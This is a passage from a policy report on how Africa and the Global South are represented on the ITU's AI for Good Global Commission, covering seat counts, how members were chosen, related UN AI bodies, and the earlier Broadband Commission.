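# African and Global South representation on the UN's AI for Good Global Commission

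## What the commission is and what it can do

The AI for Good Global Commission is an advisory body of 44 political leaders, company executives and heads of international organisations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, provides its secretariat. The commission's leaders announced its launch in Geneva on 2 July 2026, according to TeleSemana's *Líderes globales lanzan la Comisión Global de IA para el Bien* (2026). The African members drew attention because President Paul Kagame of Rwanda is one of the two co-chairs and because Africa has eight seats in all, according to Whitehead's *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (2026). According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), countries with advanced AI sectors had shaped most of the rules for the technology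 before the launch, while the countries most exposed to its consequences had the least say.

Many of those exposed countries belong to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. Sources differ on which countries it includes. The home page of the AI for Good Global Commission has a country list, apparently left over from ticket sales for a 2024 conference, that puts Singapore, Kazakhstan, China and Saudi Arabia under "Developing" along with all of Africa. Singapore and Kazakhstan have ministers on the commission, so the Global South's share of seats depends a good deal on which list one uses.

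ITU, founded in 1865, coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets technical standards and promotes internet access in places that lack it. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Governments set its direction every four years at a Plenipotentiary Conference, and a Council of 48 states governs in between (ITU 2026). Since 2017 the agency has run the AI for Good Global Summit, a yearly conference in Geneva from which the commission takes its name.

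Kagame co-chairs the commission with Marc Benioff, co-founder and chief executive of the American software company Salesforce. The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* lists Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU's Secretary-General, as "Permanent Vice-Chair". The co-chairs serve only "an initial term" of unstated length, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*, so Kagame's position may pass to someone else while ITU keeps the vice-chair. Bogdan-Martin's place looks secure for now, because ITU's member states re-elected her to a second four-year term in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

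ITU describes the commission as multistakeholder, a term for a body in which governments sit with companies, civil society, academics or technical experts. The *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published with several dozen other signatories, traces the idea's history at ITU to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process of the early 2000s that made participation by all these groups a principle of internet governance. The signatories wrote because they saw hardly any civil society or academic members on the new commission.

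### Mandate, powers and money

The AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page describes the commission's work as convening, examining and advocating. The commissioners convene once a year, at the summit in Geneva. The commission promises to examine how people, data, applications and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) work together. It advocates through "calls to action", short statements of shared priorities that are supposed to come with concrete initiatives.

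The commission also has three focus areas. "AI Trust" covers how much intervention is needed, and from whom, to make AI development responsible while allowing innovation to continue. "AI Access" covers closing gaps in infrastructure and skills, and is the only area whose description mentions developing countries. Under "AI Impact", the commission wants to identify global problems that suit AI and get governments and companies to commit to working on them.

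The second area is the most obviously relevant to African governments. It corresponds to what UN documents call the AI divide, the gap between and within countries in the computing power, data, skills and connections needed to build and use AI. In *Together for AI for Good*, a speech to the July summit, Bogdan-Martin (2026) said that developed countries were adopting AI more than twice as fast as developing ones, and that 2.2 billion people were still offline. The *Strategic Overview* adds narrower subjects related to this gap, including reliable data in multiple languages and the effects of concentrating computing power and data in few hands.

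Neither document gives the commission any power to make rules. It cannot bind a government or a company, even its own members, and anyone may ignore its calls to action. Its strength may lie in what those members can offer. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists the heads of Nvidia and Amazon and the president of Microsoft among the founding members, and they can commit chips, cloud computing or training money without waiting for a vote. An African minister could therefore leave the annual meeting with a valuable offer, but it would come from a company, which would set the terms.

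The *Strategic Overview*, about a page on scope, purpose and leadership, is the closest thing to terms of reference that the commission has published. The commission does not appear to have published a budget, voting rules, terms of office or a procedure for choosing members. It also does not cite a resolution of ITU's member states as its basis. These gaps could matter more to a small state than to a large company. A minister from Togo can use voting rules to count votes and block a text, but without such rules, influence is likely to depend on resources and access to the secretariat.

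The commission's funding is also hard to trace. On 30 March 2026, three months before the launch, Bogdan-Martin reported to the Council on all of the agency's AI work. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes an inventory of more than 100 AI activities and a request for additional funding, but does not mention a commission. When the Council met in April and May, it divided more than 11 million Swiss francs of savings among many purposes, including short-term staffing for AI for Good and other initiatives, but ITU did not name the commission there either. The secretariat most likely draws on the general AI for Good operation, though ITU does not seem to have confirmed this or disclosed whether the member companies contribute.

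### The first meeting and what followed

Before the meeting, Benioff told the news site Axios that the commissioners would look for opportunities to act together on AI infrastructure, trust and safety, and uses of AI in health, education, food security and disaster response. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, which gave the meeting date as 8 July, said cohesive and concrete goals would be difficult to reach because governments are far apart on regulation and many want more control over their own technology. It said the group would probably have the most success in bringing AI to people without internet access.

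The public record of what the meeting agreed is one sentence in ITU's closing statement of 10 July, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The statement names Kagame and Benioff as co-chairs and Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair, and reports that the commissioners "called for urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions". IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, summarised the outcome in nearly the same words. Trust, access and solutions are the commission's three focus areas under slightly different names, and an earlier version of the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page listed all three on 30 June, before the members had met. On the public evidence, the first meeting endorsed an agenda drafted beforehand. It may have done more in private, but no minutes seem to be available.

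The closing statement did contain more concrete news, but ITU credited none of it to the commission. The agency announced a Focus Group on Agentic AI, to work on trusted digital identities for AI agents, and three new partners for its AI Skills Coalition, a training programme. Partner2Connect, an ITU coalition to connect people who are offline, had passed its target of $100 billion. These channels are older than the commission and have their own staff and procedures, so a government that wants training or cables can use them without a seat on the commission.

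Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister and a member of the commission, spoke publicly about what it might do at a session on 8 July, which Bogdan-Martin moderated to introduce the new body. MDDI's *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Response* (2026) records her hope that the commission would build partnerships on a scale that individual countries could not manage alone. She said it could help countries learn from each other's experience, get guidance on keeping some autonomy in choosing whom to partner with, what to buy and on what terms, and work out together how to make the use of AI last beyond single projects.

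Teo's second wish, for guidance on bargaining with AI suppliers, is the most interesting for Africa, since a government that buys nearly all its AI from abroad has the most to gain from good advice on terms. But the request is awkward because Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE all have people on the commission that would give this advice.

The commission appears to have done little in public since July. By August it had added a line to its website about new commissioners due to join, and had removed "civil society" from its description of the groups it brings together. Its blog section was empty. News coverage from August to early December 2026 appears to contain no call to action, report or pledge in the commission's name. The commission meets once a year, so some quiet between meetings is reasonable, and five months is early to judge it. But in the launch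 text carried by ITEdgeNews, ITU had promoted it as a group that would work "at the speed the technology demands".

ITU's governments could have addressed the commission in November, when 179 member states met in Doha for the Plenipotentiary Conference. They agreed to promote secure and interoperable AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills, according to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026). Gibson's account of the outcome doesn't mention the commission. The full texts might, but ITU restricts the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

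Those texts would also show whether ITU, the commission's host, faces new limits on its AI work. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* reported that, before the conference, the United States proposed prohibiting ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. It is not publicly known whether any of that proposal survived. If it did, the secretariat would have trouble supporting the commission's work on trust, which is largely about how much intervention AI needs. Work on access would be much less affected, because ITU's members have just told it to pursue skills and infrastructure.

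### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

The commission is easy to confuse with two other UN bodies on AI that were in the news during the same fortnight. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, created both in 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring forum open to all member states, and companies, academics and civil society also take part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who report to the UN on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

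| | Who created it | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good Global Commission | ITU, with Kagame and Benioff, 2026 | 44 founding members, with more to come | Calls to action |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly, 2025 | All UN member states, plus other stakeholders | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Scientific Panel | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Scientific reports |

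The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July, just before the summit. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue's purpose is to discuss international cooperation and share lessons, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, so, like the commission, it does not make binding rules. Every government has an equal seat in the Dialogue by right, whereas most African governments have no seat on the commission.

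The consultations before the Dialogue also showed that governments would use such a seat to push for capacity-building. ITU received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first. So African ministers on the commission who press for skills and infrastructure are arguing for something that governments in general already want. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

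The Scientific Panel differs from both because its members serve independently of any government or company. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs. In its preliminary report, released a week before the Dialogue, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do.

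ITU is involved in all three bodies, since it also belongs to the joint secretariat of the Dialogue and the Panel. In July, signatories to the ECNL letter asked Bogdan-Martin to clarify how the commission relates to the other two. Before the letter, the commission's website carried a sentence stating that its work would "complement" theirs. The same sentence was there in August, with no further explanation.

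## Who holds the 44 seats

Leaders of companies or investment firms hold 27 of the commission's 44 seats, according to the founding list that ITEdgeNews published with the launch text. National governments hold eight. The table sorts the members by the office the list gives for each.

| Type of member | Seats | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | 8 | Presidents of Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland; ministers from Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo |
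| Regional organisation | 1 | African Union |
| International organisations | 5 | ITU, UN Development Programme, UNESCO, World Intellectual Property Organization, World Trade Organization |
| Companies and investment firms | 27 | Accenture, Adecco, Amazon, Anthropic, ArcelorMittal, Bel, Bharti, Cohere, FedEx, Fusion Fund, FYI.AI, Google, Grab, LSEG, Microsoft, MTN, Nvidia, Orange, Pfizer, Qualcomm, Reliance, Roche, Sakana AI, Salesforce, Social Capital, Vodafone, ZTE |
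| Industry association | 1 | GSMA |
| Foundations and similar bodies | 2 | The B Team, Human Technology Foundation |
| Total | 44 | |

Some of these placements are debatable. The GSMA is the mobile network operators' trade body, and the B Team is a non-profit led largely by business figures. Counting both as business would give that group 29 of the 44 seats, about two-thirds. Insurgente's *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026), a short, critical piece on a Spanish-language political news site, also counted 27 seats for companies and investment funds.

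Reports differ on the total as well. Jane Munga, who studies African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, gives the commission "forty members" in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026). She was probably rounding the figure in ITU's launch text, which has "more than 40 Founding Members" above a numbered list of 44. The Kigali newspaper *The New Times* gave the total as 44 in an article that appeared on allAfrica as *Rwanda* (2026).

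Most of the 27 companies come from rich countries. Twelve have their head offices in the United States and eight in Europe, if Accenture counts as Irish. Two are based in India, and one each in Canada, China, Japan, Singapore and South Africa. The country list on the AI for Good Global Commission website, which treats Singapore and China as developing, would put six of the eight governments but only five of the companies in the Global South. The other 22 companies own most of the chips, cloud services and money that the commission could mobilise.

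### Africa's share

Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo hold four of the eight national government seats, but less than a tenth of all 44 seats. Europe and Asia have two government seats each. The African Union (AU) brings the number of African policymakers to five out of nine, so Munga is right that Africa has the largest group of policymakers on the commission. Its share of the whole commission is much smaller, even if African representation is defined generously.

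| What one counts as an African seat | Seats | Share of all 44 |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | 4 | 9% |
| The above and the African Union | 5 | 11% |
| The above and MTN, an African company | 6 | 14% |
| The above and two Africans who head global organisations | 8 | 18% |

Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 member states, or 28 percent, and about 19 percent of the world's people. It would hold about twelve of the commission's 44 seats if they were allocated by number of member states, and about eight if by population.

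Writing for the African technology site iAfrica, Whitehead also gave the number as eight. The two extra seats are most likely those of Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Nigerian who heads the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Khaled El-Enany, the Egyptian who heads UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The site tagged the article "WTO", which fits this reading. Counting by birthplace would give nine, because James Manyika, who represents Google, was born in Zimbabwe.

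Okonjo-Iweala and El-Enany don't represent Africa as a minister represents a country, because the founding treaties of their organisations forbid them to take instructions from any government. Okonjo-Iweala, a former finance minister of Nigeria, may well raise African concerns at the annual meeting, but no African government can tell her which ones to raise. Counting by nationality would also give the United States a seat through Bogdan-Martin, who is American, although the US government has none.

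The AU's seat is more clearly African, and the AU is the only regional organisation with a seat. Lerato Mataboge, its Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, represents it. According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — H.E. Lerato Dorothy Mataboge*, she was previously deputy director-general of South Africa's trade department and an economic diplomat in Washington. She also worked on the negotiations for the African Continental Free Trade Area, and from 2012 to 2018 she chaired a South African committee on the North-South Corridor, one of the AU's priority infrastructure projects. Her background is more in trade and infrastructure than in AI. That experience should be useful, since access is one of the commission's three focus areas.

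For the 50 African countries without a minister or president on the commission, Mataboge is the only official link to it. She can present priorities they have already agreed on, such as those in the AU's AI strategy, but she can't commit their budgets or change their laws. How much she can do for them also depends on whether they agree. *Africa's Path to Amplified AI Influence on the Global Stage* (2026), an article by the German software company SAP, quotes a hope for "54 nations aligning where they can" instead of negotiating one by one.

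MTN's seat has a weaker claim to count as representation. The Johannesburg company runs mobile networks in many African countries, but its chief executive, Ralph Mupita, answers to shareholders. In ITWeb's *Mupita appointed to new AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), Mupita said that AI could advance health, education, food security and industrial productivity, and that it had to be safe, ethical and globally inclusive. MTN aims to get 30 billion rand of value from AI within three to five years, according to the same article. MTN and African governments both want wider networks, but they may disagree about prices, taxes and licence conditions.

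Besides MTN, Vodafone and Orange also have large African operations, as Munga points out, and so does Bharti, through Airtel Africa. The commission therefore has as many mobile operators with large African businesses as it has African governments. That might help if the commission takes up connectivity, because the companies that would build the networks are already members. African ministers would also be discussing access with the firms they regulate at home.

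Five is probably the best single figure for Africa's political representation, since it counts everyone on the list who answers to African governments. The four national governments with seats, those of Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Namibia, govern only about one African in six. Nigeria has roughly 240 million people, and the other three countries have fewer than 30 million between them. No North African government has a seat, and neither do Kenya, Ethiopia or South Africa.

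Some of these countries could pass on requests through the Africa AI Council, set up by Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, to guide AI development on the continent. According to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*, the alliance received more than 400 applications for the council from 57 nationalities. The council's seven ministers include Bosun Tijani of Nigeria and Cina Lawson of Togo, who are both on the commission, and Paula Ingabire, a member of Kagame's government. The other four come from Algeria, Chad, Kenya and Zimbabwe. Namibia's minister is not among the seven, so she would need another way to coordinate with her colleagues.

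### Regions and powers without a government

Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia, the Arab states and the Pacific have no national government on the founding list. Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific have no company on it either. India is represented only by business, through Mukesh Ambani of Reliance and Sunil Bharti Mittal of Bharti. The AU seat gives Egypt, Morocco and the other Arab countries of North Africa an indirect link, which the Gulf states and the Levant lack.

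The commission includes six Global South governments if Singapore and Kazakhstan count, and four, all of them African, if they don't. In the second case, others might expect ministers from Namibia or Togo to speak for Bolivia, Bangladesh and Fiji as well, although nobody in those countries chose them and those countries often have different problems. A Pacific island state, for example, may care most about the cost of undersea cables, while Nigeria has to find work for a very large number of young people.

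The Arab states may have come close to having a seat. Before the launch, Axios reported that the members would include technology policymakers from Kazakhstan, Namibia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Nigeria, but the published list includes only the other four countries, with no Saudi member. The Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, was in Geneva that week. *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva* (MCIT, 2026), his ministry's account of the trip, describes it as part of the Global Dialogue and doesn't mention the commission. The published list should take precedence over the earlier report. Saudi Arabia may have been on a draft and withdrawn, or may not have confirmed in time, but neither ITU nor the ministry seems to have explained the difference.

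Alswaha met ministers from Qatar, Pakistan, Costa Rica and Barbados, which are in four of the five regions without a government on the commission. Ministers from those regions were evidently willing to travel to Geneva to talk about AI, which also makes it harder to attribute the gaps in government representation to logistics.

The governments of the United States and China are also conspicuously absent, though companies from both countries have seats. The twelve American companies include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and ZTE represents Chinese industry. It is not publicly known whether ITU invited either government. The United States proposed keeping ITU out of AI governance, which suggests it would have been reluctant to join.

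African governments may find meetings calmer without the US and Chinese governments, and small states may get more of the speaking time. But Nvidia can't promise chips that the US government won't let it export, and ZTE can't speak for the Chinese government on loans for digital infrastructure. An African minister who wants a change in either policy has to raise it elsewhere, such as at the Global Dialogue or in a bilateral meeting.

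### How ITU chose the members

ITU appears to have filled the seats by invitation. The clearest evidence is *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (2026), a release from Teo's ministry in Singapore, MDDI, which states that ITU invited her to be a founding member. The co-chairs may also have helped choose the members, since Teo congratulated Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin at the summit on "putting together this remarkable group of people", according to MDDI's transcript. ITU does not seem to have published a call for nominations or a list of those who declined.

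Invitation lets the secretariat recruit people who are unlikely to apply, such as the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon, and it can be faster than having governments agree on every name. The drawback for Africa is that its seats depend on the secretariat's goodwill. On ITU's own Council, by contrast, member states have agreed that 13 of the 48 seats go to African countries. That is 27 percent, almost exactly the continent's share of UN membership. All ITU member states elect the Council at the Plenipotentiary Conference, under public rules. The commission has no comparable rules to protect the seats of Namibia or Togo, or to guarantee that another African country would replace them.

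When ITU assembled the commission, it had recently helped select the 40 members of the Scientific Panel through a more open process. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, issued a public call for candidates in October 2025, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office then reviewed the candidates, and Guterres called the result "geographically diverse and gender-balanced" in a UN press release. The General Assembly made the final decision, so African governments could vote on the whole list.

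At least four of the panel's members, or a tenth of the total, are African. The UN's *Panel Members* lists the computer scientist Rita Orji under Nigeria. AI4D, a network that supports AI research in Africa, welcomed the appointment of Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso. The South African researcher Vukosi Marivate and the Ethiopian researcher Girmaw Abebe Tadesse are also members. Those four alone give Africa a share of the panel close to the 11 percent of commission seats that African governments and the AU hold.

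The panel covers more of the world than the commission does. ITU says its members come "from every region", and they include Alvitta Ottley from Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people. An expert from a small country can apply to an open call even if their government has no standing with the organisers. The commission invited people who already held powerful positions, so a region with few global companies or well-connected ministers was easy to miss.

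Nationality is an imperfect guide on the panel as well. Orji teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada, and IDRC, a Canadian development research agency, counted her as one of two Canadians appointed. Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg and the founding coordinator of an AI centre in Burkina Faso. Tadesse works for Microsoft, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. None of them represents an African government, but they can affect which problems the panel studies. Bissyandé promised to argue for assessments centred on "the lived realities of developing countries".

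The commission could fill some of its gaps by adding members. According to the AI for Good Global Commission website, new commissioners will broaden the group's "expertise and stakeholder perspectives", but the site does not mention regions. By early December 2026, ITU did not appear to have named anyone new, and the founding list remained the latest full list of members. Additions could also reduce Africa's share. If ten people joined and none were African, the five policymakers' share would fall from 11 percent to 9 percent.

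## Annalena Baerbock's answer on power for the Global South

Africa's small share of the commission is part of a larger problem that came up on stage at the July summit. Someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then President of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". The question, as reported, was about the UN as a whole, not the AI for Good Global Commission, but it could equally be asked of the commission.

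The only published account of Baerbock's reply appears to be *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a Tech Policy Press article that quotes three short passages. Baerbock said, "The UN is always the sum of 193 member states", and called it "almost impossible" to get them all to agree. She also said, "We would never be able to build this again."

Stokel-Walker names neither the questioner nor the session. The question may have been asked at a summit panel on AI and humanitarian work, which Tony Maciulis of the American media company GZERO moderated. Baerbock sat on it with Microsoft president Brad Smith and three UN officials, according to GZERO Media's *Global Stage* (2026). GZERO released the recording on 9 July, a day before Stokel-Walker's article. GZERO Media's *Can AI help solve global crises* reports that the panel also discussed the gap between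 countries that can fully use AI and those that lack the infrastructure and data. That topic fits the question, but GZERO's summary doesn't mention the exchange, and there seems to be no public transcript. ITU had also listed Baerbock among the summit's featured speakers, so she may have answered the question in another session.

It is unclear what "this" refers to in the third quotation. Stokel-Walker introduces it with a remark about AI capability being concentrated in a handful of states, so Baerbock could conceivably have meant something in the AI industry, but she most likely meant the UN itself. Jewish Insider's *U.N. General Assembly president criticizes Board of Peace* (2026) reports that on 17 July, at the Aspen Security Forum in Colorado, she said it was "not so easy to build another institution" and that the Board of Peace, the US-led body that manages the ceasefire in Gaza, could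 never replace the UN. osna.fm's *Baerbock Calls for UN Security Council Reform to Combat Gridlock* quotes her as saying in another interview that if the UN's organisations didn't exist, "we would have to reinvent them today". Only a recording of the Geneva session could settle the question.

If that reading is right, Baerbock argued roughly that the UN can give the Global South only what its members agree to give, and they will almost never all agree. But in 1945 governments did agree to create an assembly in which every state has a vote. She would then be saying that they wouldn't agree to that today, so the countries that benefit from the assembly should protect it.

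Baerbock had made most of this argument before. In April she told Euronews (2026) that the UN was a collection of "very diverse member states", and compared it to a criminal code, which nobody would abolish just because murders still happen. In June she told the German news agency dpa that the days of solving everything at the UN "by consensus and friendly diplomacy are over", according to Malaysia's Bernama agency.

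Baerbock had used the image of the table herself when she launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025. In that speech, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (Baerbock, 2025), she said that a handful of companies controlled nearly half of global AI research, that only a few nations hosted the data centres, and that most of the world, "especially the Global South", was on the sidelines. She proposed building capacity everywhere and making sure all nations had "a place at the table". The questioner in Geneva was in effect asking what such a place was worth. In the passages that Stokel-Walker quotes, Baerbock explains why countries should keep their place but not how they could turn it into power.

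### A vote in the General Assembly and a seat on the commission

The General Assembly doesn't need unanimous agreement among its 193 member governments, which is fairly described as "almost impossible." It decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and important ones by two-thirds. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, slightly more than two-thirds of all member states, so it can pass any resolution if its members vote together.

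In February 2026, for example, the Assembly approved the 40 members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to a policy brief by the South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries. The other 72 states didn't vote, and the panel began work three weeks later.

A General Assembly vote is weak because it binds hardly anyone outside the UN. The Assembly can create a panel or a forum, but its resolutions on AI are recommendations that AI companies and their home governments may ignore. It has trouble collecting even the budget contributions it can require from member states. At a press briefing in Geneva in February, a journalist told Baerbock that the United States had recently paid $160 million of the more than $4 billion it owed. She replied that this was "obviously not in full", according to *Full Transcript of Press Briefing by H.E. Annalena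 Baerbock* (2026).

Another journalist at the briefing brought up leaders who could not attend the Assembly's high-level week in New York. Baerbock said that a seat and a voice for everybody meant "that they have to be able to come to the different meeting places". She added that the rules on this had not always been followed, and that she and António Guterres had asked the United States, as host country, to comply. Access could matter for African governments in May 2027, when the Global Dialogue moves from Geneva to New York.

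Four African governments sit on the commission with the heads of some of the companies whose products they want. A minister from Togo can ask Nvidia's chief executive for chips in person, which a vote at the UN in New York would not make possible. A seat is therefore probably more useful than a vote to a government that wants something specific, such as computing power or training, while a vote is more useful for creating a lasting institution or putting a common position on record. Neither lets governments write rules that Microsoft or Google must follow. Most governments of the Global South have no seat on the commission, and companies far outnumber those that do.

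Baerbock emphasized the kind of help the commission might provide. In an interview at the summit that GZERO Media (2026) published on 13 July, she argued that AI was no cure-all for development and that even the most advanced tools could not reach people without reliable internet, telecommunications and basic technology. Putting these first makes sense for a country where many people are offline, but it doesn't answer the question about power, because a country could connect everyone and still have no say over the AI its people use.

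The South Centre's brief, published in May, before the commission existed, argues that AI governance has spread over many forums with overlapping agendas, and that this has in some cases pushed developing countries' priorities aside. It calls for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to bring the various efforts together. A small foreign ministry with one or two people working on AI can't prepare properly for every summit, so another annual meeting could leave Namibia's officials, for example, with less time for the Dialogue.

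### Acting without all 193 states

Baerbock gave a more practical answer on 6 July, a few days before the article appeared, speaking to the press at the opening of the Global Dialogue. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026), she said governments didn't have to wait for a global structure that all 193 member states accept. They could act alone or form alliances across regions, as they had done on climate and human rights.

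Her example was India's response to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into undressed images. India told the company that the app could not operate in its market with this feature, and according to Baerbock the company disabled it "within a very short time". In this case a Global South government exercised power over an AI company without needing the UN or the commission.

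Most African governments would find this hard to copy. India has more than 1.4 billion people, so a company loses a great deal if it has to leave. Togo has fewer than ten million, so a company might well withdraw rather than change its product. Africa as a whole has about as many people as India, but its governments would have to adopt similar rules and enforce them at the same time, and they don't appear to have done this for AI. Nigeria may be the only one of the four on the commission that could try it alone.

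One of Baerbock's African examples also concerned safety. She quoted a teenager from Rwanda who had warned, at a meeting on preventing genocide, that people could use social media platforms to prepare another genocide. African governments often ask for infrastructure and skills first, but some also have strong reasons to want limits on technology companies.

At the same event, a Swiss journalist asked about the global AI fund that Guterres had proposed. According to the South Centre, Guterres had called in New Delhi in February for $3 billion to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Baerbock expected the UN to set up the fund before the next Dialogue but gave no amount. She said that in a world with "billions and trillions, money is hardly the challenge". This is hard to reconcile with her February briefing, in which she said the UN had a severe liquidity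 crisis and was cutting humanitarian aid. Her term ended in September, so her successor is responsible for getting the fund through the Assembly.

### Influence through technical standards

Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, was even less hopeful than Baerbock about global rules. On a panel at the summit, he said binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, Stokel-Walker reported. That left "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that apply to users wherever they live. If he is right, people in Lagos or Windhoek already use AI under rules written by officials in Brussels, Washington or Beijing, or by company lawyers, and will continue to for some time.

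Several speakers at the summit recommended technical standards as the best alternative. A standard is an agreed specification or test. ITU's are voluntary, but a company has to meet one to make a sale if a government has written it into law or a large customer has written it into a contract. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, said that standards give a company credibility and access to markets, and make it "more bankable". Bilel Jamoussi of ITU's standardisation bureau called them the most practical way to start cooperating on AI governance.

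China's behaviour suggests that Lamanauskas, Metzger and Jamoussi have a point about the value of standards, though all three work for organisations that produce standards and would be expected to think highly of them. In March 2025 ITU adopted a recommendation, F.748.44, on how to benchmark foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Its backers are now turning it into a testing system, led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines), which will hold its next meeting in Hangzhou. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer knew what ITU was, while his friends in China "have planned it, they have organized themselves".

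African governments have one clear advantage here, because any ITU member state can join the standards work without an invitation. But the work takes engineers who can write proposals and defend them at meetings over several years, and a country that sends few of them will mostly receive standards that others have written. For example, a model could pass a benchmark that tests it in English, Chinese and French but not in Hausa or Kinyarwanda, and still give poor medical advice to many people in Nigeria or Rwanda. A ministry that relied on the result to buy the model would have no warning. An expert who was present when the group chose the languages could easily have raised the problem.

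A small state may well gain more influence over AI's rules by sending two engineers to a standards group than by sending a minister to the commission each year. Several countries could also share the expense of one team. However, while standards can settle how to test a model or verify an AI agent's identity, they don't determine who gets chips or who pays when an AI system does harm.

### How many countries take part

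The best-known figure on exclusion from AI governance comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres had appointed. The report found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries were party to all of them.

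Participation has grown since then. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, according to the South Centre. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chaired the Global Dialogue, told the press on its first day that 170 countries were present, although the co-chairs' later summary put the number at 163 delegations. Even by the lower count, only 30 UN members were absent. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2024 count, which nobody seems to have repeated, and attending a two-day meeting is much weaker involvement than helping to write a text.

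Egriselda López of El Salvador, the other co-chair, said that member states would decide in 2027 on "common understandings" about AI governance, based on the co-chairs' summary and the Scientific Panel's report.

Guterres has since asked for more. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He had warned in July that people alive today might be "the last generation able to set the terms" for living with machines, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A binding treaty within a year looks unlikely if Baerbock and Lamanauskas are right about the politics. A voluntary framework is more realistic, since the General Assembly could adopt one by majority vote. Guterres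 leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

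## The Broadband Commission and what it did for Africa

Kagame co-chaired the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which promoted internet access, from 2010 to 2025. ITU then launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which follows the same model. Like the new commission, the Broadband Commission had no power to make rules, so its record is the best available evidence of what African governments can expect from a commission of this type.

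### Founders, members and methods

ITU, UNESCO, Kagame and the Mexican telecoms billionaire Carlos Slim founded the Broadband Commission in 2010, according to its closing statement. They were responding to then UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's call for more effort on the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's development targets at the time. Kagame and Slim became co-chairs, and the heads of ITU and UNESCO became vice-chairs. By 2012 the Commission had more than 50 members, including ministers, chief executives, heads of UN agencies and academics, according to ITU's *UN Broadband Commission for Digital Development names eight new Commissioners* (2012).

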